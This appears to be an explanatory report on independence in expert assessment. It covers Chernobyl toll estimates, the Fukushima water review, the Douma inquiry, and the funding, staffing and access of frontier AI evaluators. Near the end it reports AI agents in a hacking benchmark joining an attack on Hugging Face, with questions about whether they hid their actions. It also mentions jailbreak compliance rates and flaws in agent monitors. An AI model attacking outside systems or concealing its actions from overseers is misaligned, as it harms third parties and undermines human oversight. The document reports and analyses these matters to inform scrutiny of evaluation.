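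Fairlie and Sumner reproduce the health group's table, which divides the exposed population into four groups:

| Group | People | Average dose (millisieverts) | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, 1986–87 | 200,000 | 100 | 2,200 |
| Evacuees | 135,000 | 10 | 160 |
| Residents of strictly controlled zones | 270,000 | 50 | 1,600 |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 6,800,000 | 7 | 4,970 |

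The first three groups add up to 3,960 deaths. The news release put the projected deaths in these groups at 3,940. Its total of about 4,000 also included some 50 emergency workers who had died of acute radiation syndrome and nine children who had died of thyroid cancer. All four groups in the table add up to 8,930. In April 2006 the WHO published its own report with the larger total, and UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* gave the toll as up to 9,000. The totals differ because the WHO included the fourth group, not because it disagreed with the Forum about the science.

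In the same month, Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2006) extended the calculation to 40 countries with 570 million people. Their study from the WHO's cancer agency, *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065. Fairlie and Sumner estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide by multiplying an earlier estimate of the global collective dose, 600,000 person-sieverts, by a risk of between 5% and 10% per sievert.

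The last column below divides each projection by its collective dose, to show the risk that it implies.

| Projection | Who counts | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths | Implied risk per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | 600,000 most exposed people | about 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| WHO, 2006 | About 6 to 7 million people in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | about 84,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
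| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | 570 million people in Europe | about 285,000 | 16,000 | 6% |
| Fairlie and Sumner, 2006 | The world | 600,000 | 30,000–60,000 | 5–10% |

The highest projection (60,000) is 15 times the lowest (4,000), and its collective dose is also 15 times as large. The risk per sievert is therefore about the same in both, so the choice of population explains the entire gap.

The Forum's risk figure was at the high end. For small doses received slowly, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends radiation limits, advised halving the risk seen in the bomb survivors, to about 5% per sievert. At that rate the Forum's 4,000 would have been about 2,000 and the WHO's 9,000 about 4,200. An agency that wanted to lower every number would have used that rate. The table that Fairlie and Sumner reproduce implies that the Forum did not, although they assumed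 it had.

The same choice of risk accounts for the difference between Fairlie and Sumner's two totals. They get 60,000 if they do not adjust the risk, 30,000 if they halve it, and 40,000 if they divide it by 1.5, as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended. Cardis and colleagues used that committee's models. Their total is lower than Fairlie and Sumner's mainly because they estimated a smaller collective dose for Europe and left out the rest of the world.

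A harder question is whether very small doses cause any cancers. Fairlie and Sumner's total includes 66,000 person-sieverts for about 4 billion people outside Europe, who each received under 0.02 millisieverts over a lifetime. An average European receives roughly that much from natural sources in a week, but the calculation attributes between 3,300 and 6,600 deaths to these doses.

If instead a lifetime dose below 10 millisieverts did no harm, and everyone received the average dose for their group, the WHO's total would no longer include deaths among the 6.8 million people in the less contaminated areas, and would fall to about 4,000. Almost all of the deaths projected elsewhere would disappear too, since the average European received about 0.5 millisieverts.

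Fairlie and Sumner argue against such a threshold because a single track of radiation through a cell may be enough to start a cancer. They accept that the true risk at low doses could be higher or lower than a straight line predicts. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, chose not to project death totals at low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. In its *Report to the General Assembly* (2008), the committee put the average dose in the contaminated areas at 9 millisieverts over 20 years, about the same as a CT scan, and expected no substantial health effects there that could be attributed to radiation.

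Nobody can determine Chernobyl's death toll by counting cancer deaths. About a quarter of the 600,000 most exposed people will die of cancer anyway, so 4,000 extra deaths would raise that number by only about 3%. The increase across Europe would be far too small to see in national statistics. Cardis and colleagues gave an uncertainty interval of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths, which includes both the WHO's figure and the lower of Fairlie and Sumner's. In *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (2011), Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists suggested quoting only orders of magnitude.

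### How 4,000 became the headline

The larger total was already in the health group's draft when the Forum issued its news release. The release's first sentence called the 4,000 deaths a total, though further down it explained that they were among the 600,000 most exposed people. The release also described the number as new and credited it to more than 100 scientists. According to Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation*, the number came from a 1996 paper by seven scientists. Elisabeth Cardis, the lead author, said the paper "was never meant to make the headlines".

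In *Chernobyl's death toll*, Edwards reports that an IAEA spokeswoman called it "a bold action" to publish a figure so far below the conventional wisdom, and that the IAEA said it had wanted to counter much higher claims. Zhanat Carr, a radiation scientist at the WHO, told *New Scientist* that publishing the figure had been a "political communication tool" and perhaps not the best approach scientifically.

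The agencies had a respectable reason to want a reassuring message. The Chernobyl Forum considered damage to mental health the accident's largest public health problem, and blamed it partly on a lack of accurate information. But a reassuring message also suited the IAEA's mandate, and the choice of headline, not the calculation, lowered the publicized figure.

The critics had interests too. Harms commissioned Fairlie and Sumner's report, two foundations helped to pay for it, and her foreword ends with a plea against nuclear power. Greenpeace's *Whitewashing Chernobyl's impacts* correctly objected that the estimate of 4,000 deaths covered only 600,000 people, and Greenpeace then published a projection of about 100,000 deaths. According to an IAEA article, IAEA experts replied that such studies tried to get accurate results from unsound science.

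Fairlie and Sumner's work is easier to assess than most advocacy because they state each number they multiplied. They took their collective dose estimate from Burton Bennett, who later chaired the Chernobyl Forum. They also praised parts of the official reports, and blamed the agencies' policy-makers, not their scientists, for omitting the rest of Europe.

### Treated water from Fukushima

A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011. The plant's owner, TEPCO, has pumped water through the damaged reactors ever since to cool the melted fuel. It filters most of the radioactive substances out of the water, and by 2023 it had stored about 1.3 million cubic metres in tanks. Filtering cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because it is part of the water molecules. In April 2021 Japan decided to dilute the water and release it into the Pacific over about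 30 years, and then asked the IAEA to review the plan.

The IAEA's task force combined its own staff with experts from 11 countries, including China, Russia, South Korea and the Marshall Islands. In its July 2023 report, the task force concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. TEPCO had estimated that the most exposed people would receive no more than about 0.00003 millisieverts a year.

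The limit for tritium in the diluted water is 1,500 becquerels per litre, compared with a WHO guideline of 10,000 for drinking water. Someone who drank two litres a day at that limit would take in about 1.1 million becquerels in a year. With the standard conversion factor for tritium, that is a dose of about 0.02 millisieverts, a fiftieth of the public limit.

The report was narrower than many people assumed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote in it that the agency neither recommended nor endorsed the release. International standards require a government to show that a practice does more good than harm overall. The IAEA did not review this step, on the ground that Japan had asked for help only after making its decision. It therefore did not weigh the release against alternatives such as longer storage or mixing the water into concrete. Arjun Makhijani, one of five scientists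 advising the Pacific Islands Forum, considered this a serious failing. The five also complained that TEPCO had tested too few of its tanks, most of which held water that needed further filtering before release.

China objected most strongly. Its foreign ministry called the report hasty and denied that all the experts had agreed with it. Liu Senlin, the Chinese member of the task force, told the state newspaper *Global Times* that the IAEA had used the experts' advice only for reference. Grossi acknowledged that one or two experts might have had concerns but defended the science.

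China paid a larger share of the IAEA's regular budget than Japan did, so the agency's funding does not suggest an obvious bias towards Japan. China had its own interest in the dispute with a regional rival, and several Chinese nuclear plants release more tritium in a year than Fukushima is allowed to. The Chinese government answers that water that has touched melted fuel is different. Because of that contact, the tests for other radioactive substances were at least as important as those for tritium.

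In May 2023 the IAEA published a comparison in which its own laboratories and others in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States measured the same treated water as TEPCO. The results agreed closely, and none of the laboratories found a significant amount of any substance that TEPCO had missed. This was good evidence that TEPCO could measure accurately, but weaker evidence about the rest of the tanks, because TEPCO had supplied the water. China raised this objection to samples that Japan had collected.

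The release began on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. In September 2024 the two governments agreed that China and other countries could take their own samples under the IAEA's supervision. Chinese, South Korean and Swiss scientists collected seawater near the plant that October, and Chinese scientists took part in later rounds of sampling. In June 2025 China's customs authority said the results showed nothing abnormal and reopened trade with 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures.

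China stopped the imports again in November 2025, during a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Japanese media reported that Beijing had cited a need for more monitoring of the water, although it had announced no abnormal readings in the meantime. The best evidence for the IAEA's conclusion about the water thus comes from a government that had a strong motive to find fault with it.

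### The chemical attack at Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, residents of Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, reported a gas attack. Videos showed dozens of bodies in an apartment block. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before any international inspector had reached the town. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels had staged the attack. All five countries were members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had to investigate the reported attack, and all five had already taken a position on what had happened.

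The OPCW's fact-finding mission depended on Syrian and Russian forces for access, and it first reached the site two weeks after the attack. It never examined the bodies. Its mandate allowed it to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In March 2019 it reported "reasonable grounds" to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, probably chlorine gas. Two yellow gas cylinders were central to the case. One lay over a hole in the roof terrace of the building where most of the victims died, and the other on a bed in a different building.

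Two inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, concluded in an internal assessment that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His assessment leaked in May 2019. The second inspector, whom press reports identify as Brendan Whelan, had helped draft the mission's interim report in 2018 and complained that managers had rewritten the draft to overstate the evidence for chlorine. Laboratories had found only traces of some of the relevant compounds, and toxicologists the team consulted had doubted that the victims' symptoms matched chlorine. The journalist Jonathan Steele reported that the second inspector also said US officials had been allowed to brief the team and press the case against Syria.

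Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, ordered an inquiry into the leak. Its February 2020 report found that both men had broken the organisation's confidentiality rules. It described Henderson as a helper with a minor role who had never belonged to the mission, and noted that the second inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. Arias said the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

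The OPCW, whose managers the dissenters had criticised, commissioned the inquiry. It examined a breach of confidentiality, so it could not settle whether the OPCW had treated the dissenters fairly. Arias had earlier explained that Henderson's assessment bore on who was responsible, which lay outside the mission's mandate, and that he had therefore sent it to a new team with the power to assign blame. That is a defensible reading of the mandate. The complaint about process still has some force, because readers of the 2019 report did not learn that an engineer on the staff disagreed about the cylinders, and the OPCW never published the competing analyses side by side.

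It doesn't establish what happened in Douma. The new team reported on the attack in January 2023, after considering 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, and outside specialists' models of how the cylinders had landed and how the gas had spread. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. It also considered whether rebels had staged the scene and found no concrete evidence of this. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

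The team was part of the OPCW, so its agreement with the earlier mission is not fully independent support. But investigators outside the OPCW reached similar conclusions. A UN commission of inquiry had reported in 2018 that the evidence pointed to a cylinder dropped from a helicopter. *The New York Times* and Forensic Architecture, a London research group, came to the same view from videos and a digital model of the building.

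After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told Agence France-Presse that Syrian security officials had pressed them to deny the attack in their testimony. The government had earlier refused to let the OPCW take the cylinders away for study, and in 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed them. In this dispute, the state that controlled access appears to have distorted the evidence more than the agency did.

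### What the three disputes have in common

Each agency depended on a government with a stake in the result, and each published a finding narrower than the public's question. The Chernobyl release counted the most exposed people, the Fukushima review took Japan's decision as given, and the first Douma mission could not assign blame. Member states often set such limits when they write the mandates, but the agencies decide how plainly to state them. The IAEA stated the limits plainly in its Fukushima report but not in the first line of the Chernobyl release.

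The evidence did not support the strongest accusations. The WHO published a higher Chernobyl toll than the one in the Forum's headline, and its cancer agency published an even higher one. Chinese scientists found nothing abnormal in the sea off Fukushima, and no later investigation supported the theory that people had placed the Douma cylinders by hand. The better-founded complaints concerned a misleading headline, a question left out of a review and the handling of dissent, none of which another laboratory's measurement would have revealed.

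## Who evaluates frontier AI systems, and who pays and employs them?

AI companies control access to their unreleased systems, and NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required them to give third parties access. Anyone can buy access to a released system and test it, but evaluators need the company's invitation to test one before release or to examine how the company uses it internally. Evaluators also differ in who pays them and in what they could lose from a bad result.

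| Evaluator | Who usually pays | What an unfavourable finding could cost the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | The company | A delayed release, lost sales, a fall in the value of staff shares |
| Benchmark developers | Donors, and sometimes the companies they rank | Future contracts |
| Non-profit evaluators | Donors, though some charge the companies | Access to unreleased systems, free computing, the goodwill of donors with AI investments |
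| Commercial evaluators | The company or other customers | The contract, and any other business with the company |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Voluntary access, and the support of ministers with other aims |

### Companies that test their own systems

When a company releases a new model, it often publishes a system card, a report that includes results from tests the company commissioned, staffed and carried out itself. NPR found that these reports can contain little detail about how the company reached the results. The company's researchers may also own shares in it. If one of them holds shares worth $2 million, and her finding delays a product and lowers the share price by 10%, she loses $200,000 however careful her work was.

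Companies do not always want a low score, though. The ability to find flaws in software is both a danger and a selling point, so a high score may alarm regulators and please customers. Experts quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that calls for caution could also win the two companies political influence and appeal to investors before they listed their shares on the stock market. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a public warning because it costs the company money.

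Rivals can also test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic concluded, against its interest as a competitor, that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, meaning roughly that they behaved as people intended. It also reported worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude 4 models weaker at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a system's safeguards. Each company had good reason to look hard for faults in a competitor's models, but also a reason to soften its criticism, because it knew the competitor would be publishing a report on its models too.

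### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new and very difficult mathematics problems. The best systems at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, in a revised version of its paper.

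Few people noticed OpenAI's role until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained on an internet forum that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about it. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to a large share of them with their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

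A developer that promises not to train on a test can still benefit from seeing it. It can try several versions of a system on the problems and announce the score of the best one, as a factory might submit the lowest of three dust readings. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this or broke its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

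Epoch ran that test in April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between 25% and 10% is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, because the two tests differed. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model and probably far more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a run with less computing power. OpenAI therefore chose the more optimistic result as its headline figure, though that figure may have been accurate.

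After the complaint, Epoch prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and it now promises to disclose sponsorship and agreements on access to data. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donations and contracts. The contracts include work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and two further projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Such an audit can change the ranking, because removing a faulty problem alters every system's score. The page gives sums for nearly all the donations but none for the contracts, so an outsider can't calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from the companies it ranks.

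Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says gains on these shares would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial interest in that progress. Working for several rivals gives Epoch some protection, since OpenAI and Google each want their own system to come first.

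### METR, Apollo Research and the price of access

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit, tests whether AI systems could act on their own in dangerous ways and whether their developers could stop them. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a research group founded by a former OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept access to the companies' systems and what it calls "significant free tokens". Companies normally charge for tokens, which are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

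According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

The value of the free tokens is not public, but METR's other income has grown quickly. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 and puts METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)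 announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than METR received from all its donors that year.

Apollo Research tests AI systems for deception, among other things. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that evaluators should receive fair pay and that Apollo generally asks its clients for the market rate. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

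Both policies have merit. A fair price matters, as Gujarat's cut-price audits showed, but the agents in the E-Settle experiments were not neutral even when paid a fixed fee. METR avoids fees but depends on access that a company can withdraw before its next release and that no donor can replace.

### How close are the donors to the industry?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Sacks is not a neutral judge of Anthropic, which he publicly accused in 2025 of using fear to win regulation that suited it. But some of the ties are easy to find. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund,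 which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round.

The writer Kevin Bass made a stronger accusation in September 2026. He claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to finance METR through two charitable bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check the claim, but it cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a non-profit vehicle. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone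 to his organisation.

METR's list of supporters does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it includes pooled funds, which have their own donors, and ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out an indirect link. The link is much better documented for Epoch, whose published grants from Coefficient Giving total almost $48 million since 2022. Moskovitz's answer resolves only part of the problem. If a charity holds the shares, its founders don't get richer when Anthropic succeeds, but the charity has more to give away.

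*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a November 2026 essay by Bak-Coleman, extended the criticism to most members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, another non-profit. He traced much of their money to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Some people have also held roles at more than one of these organisations or their funders. METR board member Rajiv Dattani was once a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs a forum member called Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

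Bak-Coleman asked how the public would react if investors in BP and Shell paid, through a charity, for the organisations that inspected oil companies. He also criticised METR using its own test for conflicts of interest. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing their conflicts in full and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. METR wrote the test for people working on an assessment, but Bak-Coleman also applies it to donors. That seems fair, because an outsider who worries about a researcher's shares may also worry about a funder's.

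AFP reports that METR responded to its critics by saying it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. METR also says it relies on a wide range of independent donors to keep its evaluations trustworthy. Refusing money from companies and executives answers a charge of direct payment, and having many donors makes it easier for METR to offend one of them. But the rules METR describes do not exclude donors who own shares in AI companies, which is the arrangement its critics object to.

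Neither Sacks nor Bak-Coleman has shown that a donor changed a METR result. Cochrane measured the funding effect in medicine for companies that sponsored studies of their own products, which is weak evidence about a donor who owns part of a company and pays an evaluator through a fund. Some of METR's results have also been awkward for the industry. AI companies earn much of their income by selling AI tools, and METR's randomised trial found that experienced programmers overestimated how much such tools helped them. METR also reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, but this is weaker evidence of independence because a company may be glad to learn of a flaw it can fix.

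The donors' interests could also push METR toward finding danger, even though any shares they hold give it a reason to find safety. Many donors give money because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and METR itself warns, in describing its mission, that humanity could lose control of AI. Bass tries to combine the two incentives by arguing that frightening stories about AI raise the value of Anthropic's shares. Together, these arguments could explain any result METR might publish, so they offer little help in deciding how far to discount a particular report. The terms of METR's access are a more immediate concern because the company under evaluation sets them.

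### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from Accenture, a large consulting firm. The work includes red-teaming Anthropic's models, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing the company's safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. AFP reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

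Anthropic and Accenture already did a good deal of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI system (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) says in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture uses and helps to sell. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

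Accenture is not a third party under the ISO/IEC definition because it uses Claude. As a user, it has some reason to want Claude's faults found, but it also sells Claude services, which gives it a reason to keep those faults quiet.

A firm's size offers some protection against dependence on one client. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, which Accenture could afford to lose. Faculty is far smaller, and its managers, like an audit partner with one big client, could not lose the contract so easily. Accenture is also less tied to one AI company than its work with Anthropic suggests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI a few days before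 the one with Anthropic.

Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It also acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. CNBC reported that Anthropic was discussing embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. Whether pooled funding would remove the conflict of interest depends partly on who chooses the evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI currently make that choice.

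On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on embedded evaluation, asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture plainly fails this condition. The letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum, and some of the forum's members could do the work instead of Accenture. The condition would exclude most large consultancies and leave more of the work to the forum's members, though their interest does not make it unreasonable.

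Smaller commercial evaluators have investors to satisfy. Vals AI, which tests how well models do tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Such a firm can sell its results to businesses choosing which model to buy, which have no reason to want flattering scores. Selling tests to model developers creates a conflict of interest, because developers do have a reason to want them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on AI companies for revenue might start to "rubber-stamp" their work. Freedman was also arguing for his own proposal, since Fathom helped draft a federal bill under which the government would license evaluators.

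### Government institutes

Government institutes do not need fees or donors. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, and the United States followed with its own. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were members of a consortium that supported the American institute.

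Both institutes recruited from the industry they test. Christiano led AI safety work at the American one, and the senior staff of the British one have included former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute when it signed the 2024 agreements, joined Anthropic the following year. Christina Knight, a senior policy adviser there, went to Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. She worked on testing frontier models at both places (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). An official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to antagonise it, though these moves don't show that anyone softened a report.

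Ministers have their own aims for the institutes. In February 2025 the British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, and that July it signed a similar one with OpenAI. In a *Memorandum of Understanding* in September 2025, the British and American governments agreed to use their expertise in evaluation to "enable adoption and advance our collective security". A government that hopes to attract AI investment and buy AI systems may not welcome an alarming report about those systems.

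National rivalry can influence the choice of tests. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that September it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also tested how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but ran no equivalent test for American propaganda. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The jailbreak results may well be right, and other researchers could repeat those tests without permission from either government because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

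Britain's institute has no such option with unreleased American models. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says this instruction led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says spokespeople for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

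Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test leading models before release. The reversal is therefore well established, though accounts differ on whether the original restriction was a request or an instruction. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan was confident of access to the latest generation of models but cautious about how long any agreement would last, because Britain relies on another country's technology.

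NDTV Profit describes Britain's institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models, yet it lost access because of a decision made in Washington. A larger budget would not fix this weakness. The institute's staff now have to stay on good terms with both the companies and the American government. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal while Britain presented itself as an "honest broker" on AI, which gives British ministers another reason to avoid a public quarrel with Washington.

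### Why so few experts have no ties

Freedman told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate frontier AI. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on system safety and has worked for the British government on AI evaluations, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Evaluators also hire one another. In 2025, for example, METR hired Epoch to build a software engineering benchmark.

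The shortage comes partly from how people acquire the skills. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they keep many of their methods secret. Researchers who want to learn how these models behave during training, or how developers monitor them, usually have to work for one of those companies. Universities can study released systems but rarely have the computing power or access to follow a new model from the start. Experts in biology or computer security can learn their subjects elsewhere, but they still need someone who knows how to draw out everything the model can do.

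Many of these experts own shares because equity is a large part of pay at AI companies. Start-ups pay in equity to save cash and to retain staff, who usually earn their shares over several years. Company rules restrict when people can sell, and the shares have no public market before a stock listing. A researcher may therefore leave for an evaluator and still have most of her savings in the company she is about to assess. Listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would make selling easier, but probably not at once, because companies often bar early shareholders from selling for some months afterwards.

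An evaluator can turn away people with financial ties to AI companies, keep them off particular assessments, or accept them and disclose the ties. Turning them away removes the clearest financial conflict, but it also excludes some of the people best able to notice when a company has tested its model badly. Apollo keeps them off the relevant evaluation, which works only if enough other people have the same skills. METR says it weighs "required skills and potential bias", according to NPR, and with fewer than 50 staff it may often have no equally skilled substitute. With disclosure, readers learn about the interest but not how much it affected the result.

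Shares are also easier to deal with than friendships or career hopes, because a researcher can sell shares or give them to charity but can't easily give up her former colleagues, who may also be her future employers. METR's disclosure about close personal relationships covered such ties. But evaluators don't all have to come from the same circle. Bloomfield came to AI from nuclear safety, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, pointed out to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate AI too. These outsiders have fewer ties to the companies, but they would need time, computing power and access to learn what the insiders already know.

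## How much control does the evaluated AI company keep?

Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company's permission to enter the building, see internal data, talk to staff and publish what it learns. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 as partnerships with a company. The other three covered freely downloadable models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

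### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when hundreds of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, an AI safety non-profit, to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR and works at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

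METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six closely matched questions METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but a yes could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The agreement excluded several awkward topics, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its own investigation was adequate.

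OpenAI at first planned for the team to spend two days on its premises. It gave the team about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and said it had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some the team already had. The team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total, about a fifth of which were in the first set.

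METR says the later visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report significantly. The outcome reflects well on OpenAI, but the published terms did not entitle METR to a second or third visit.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

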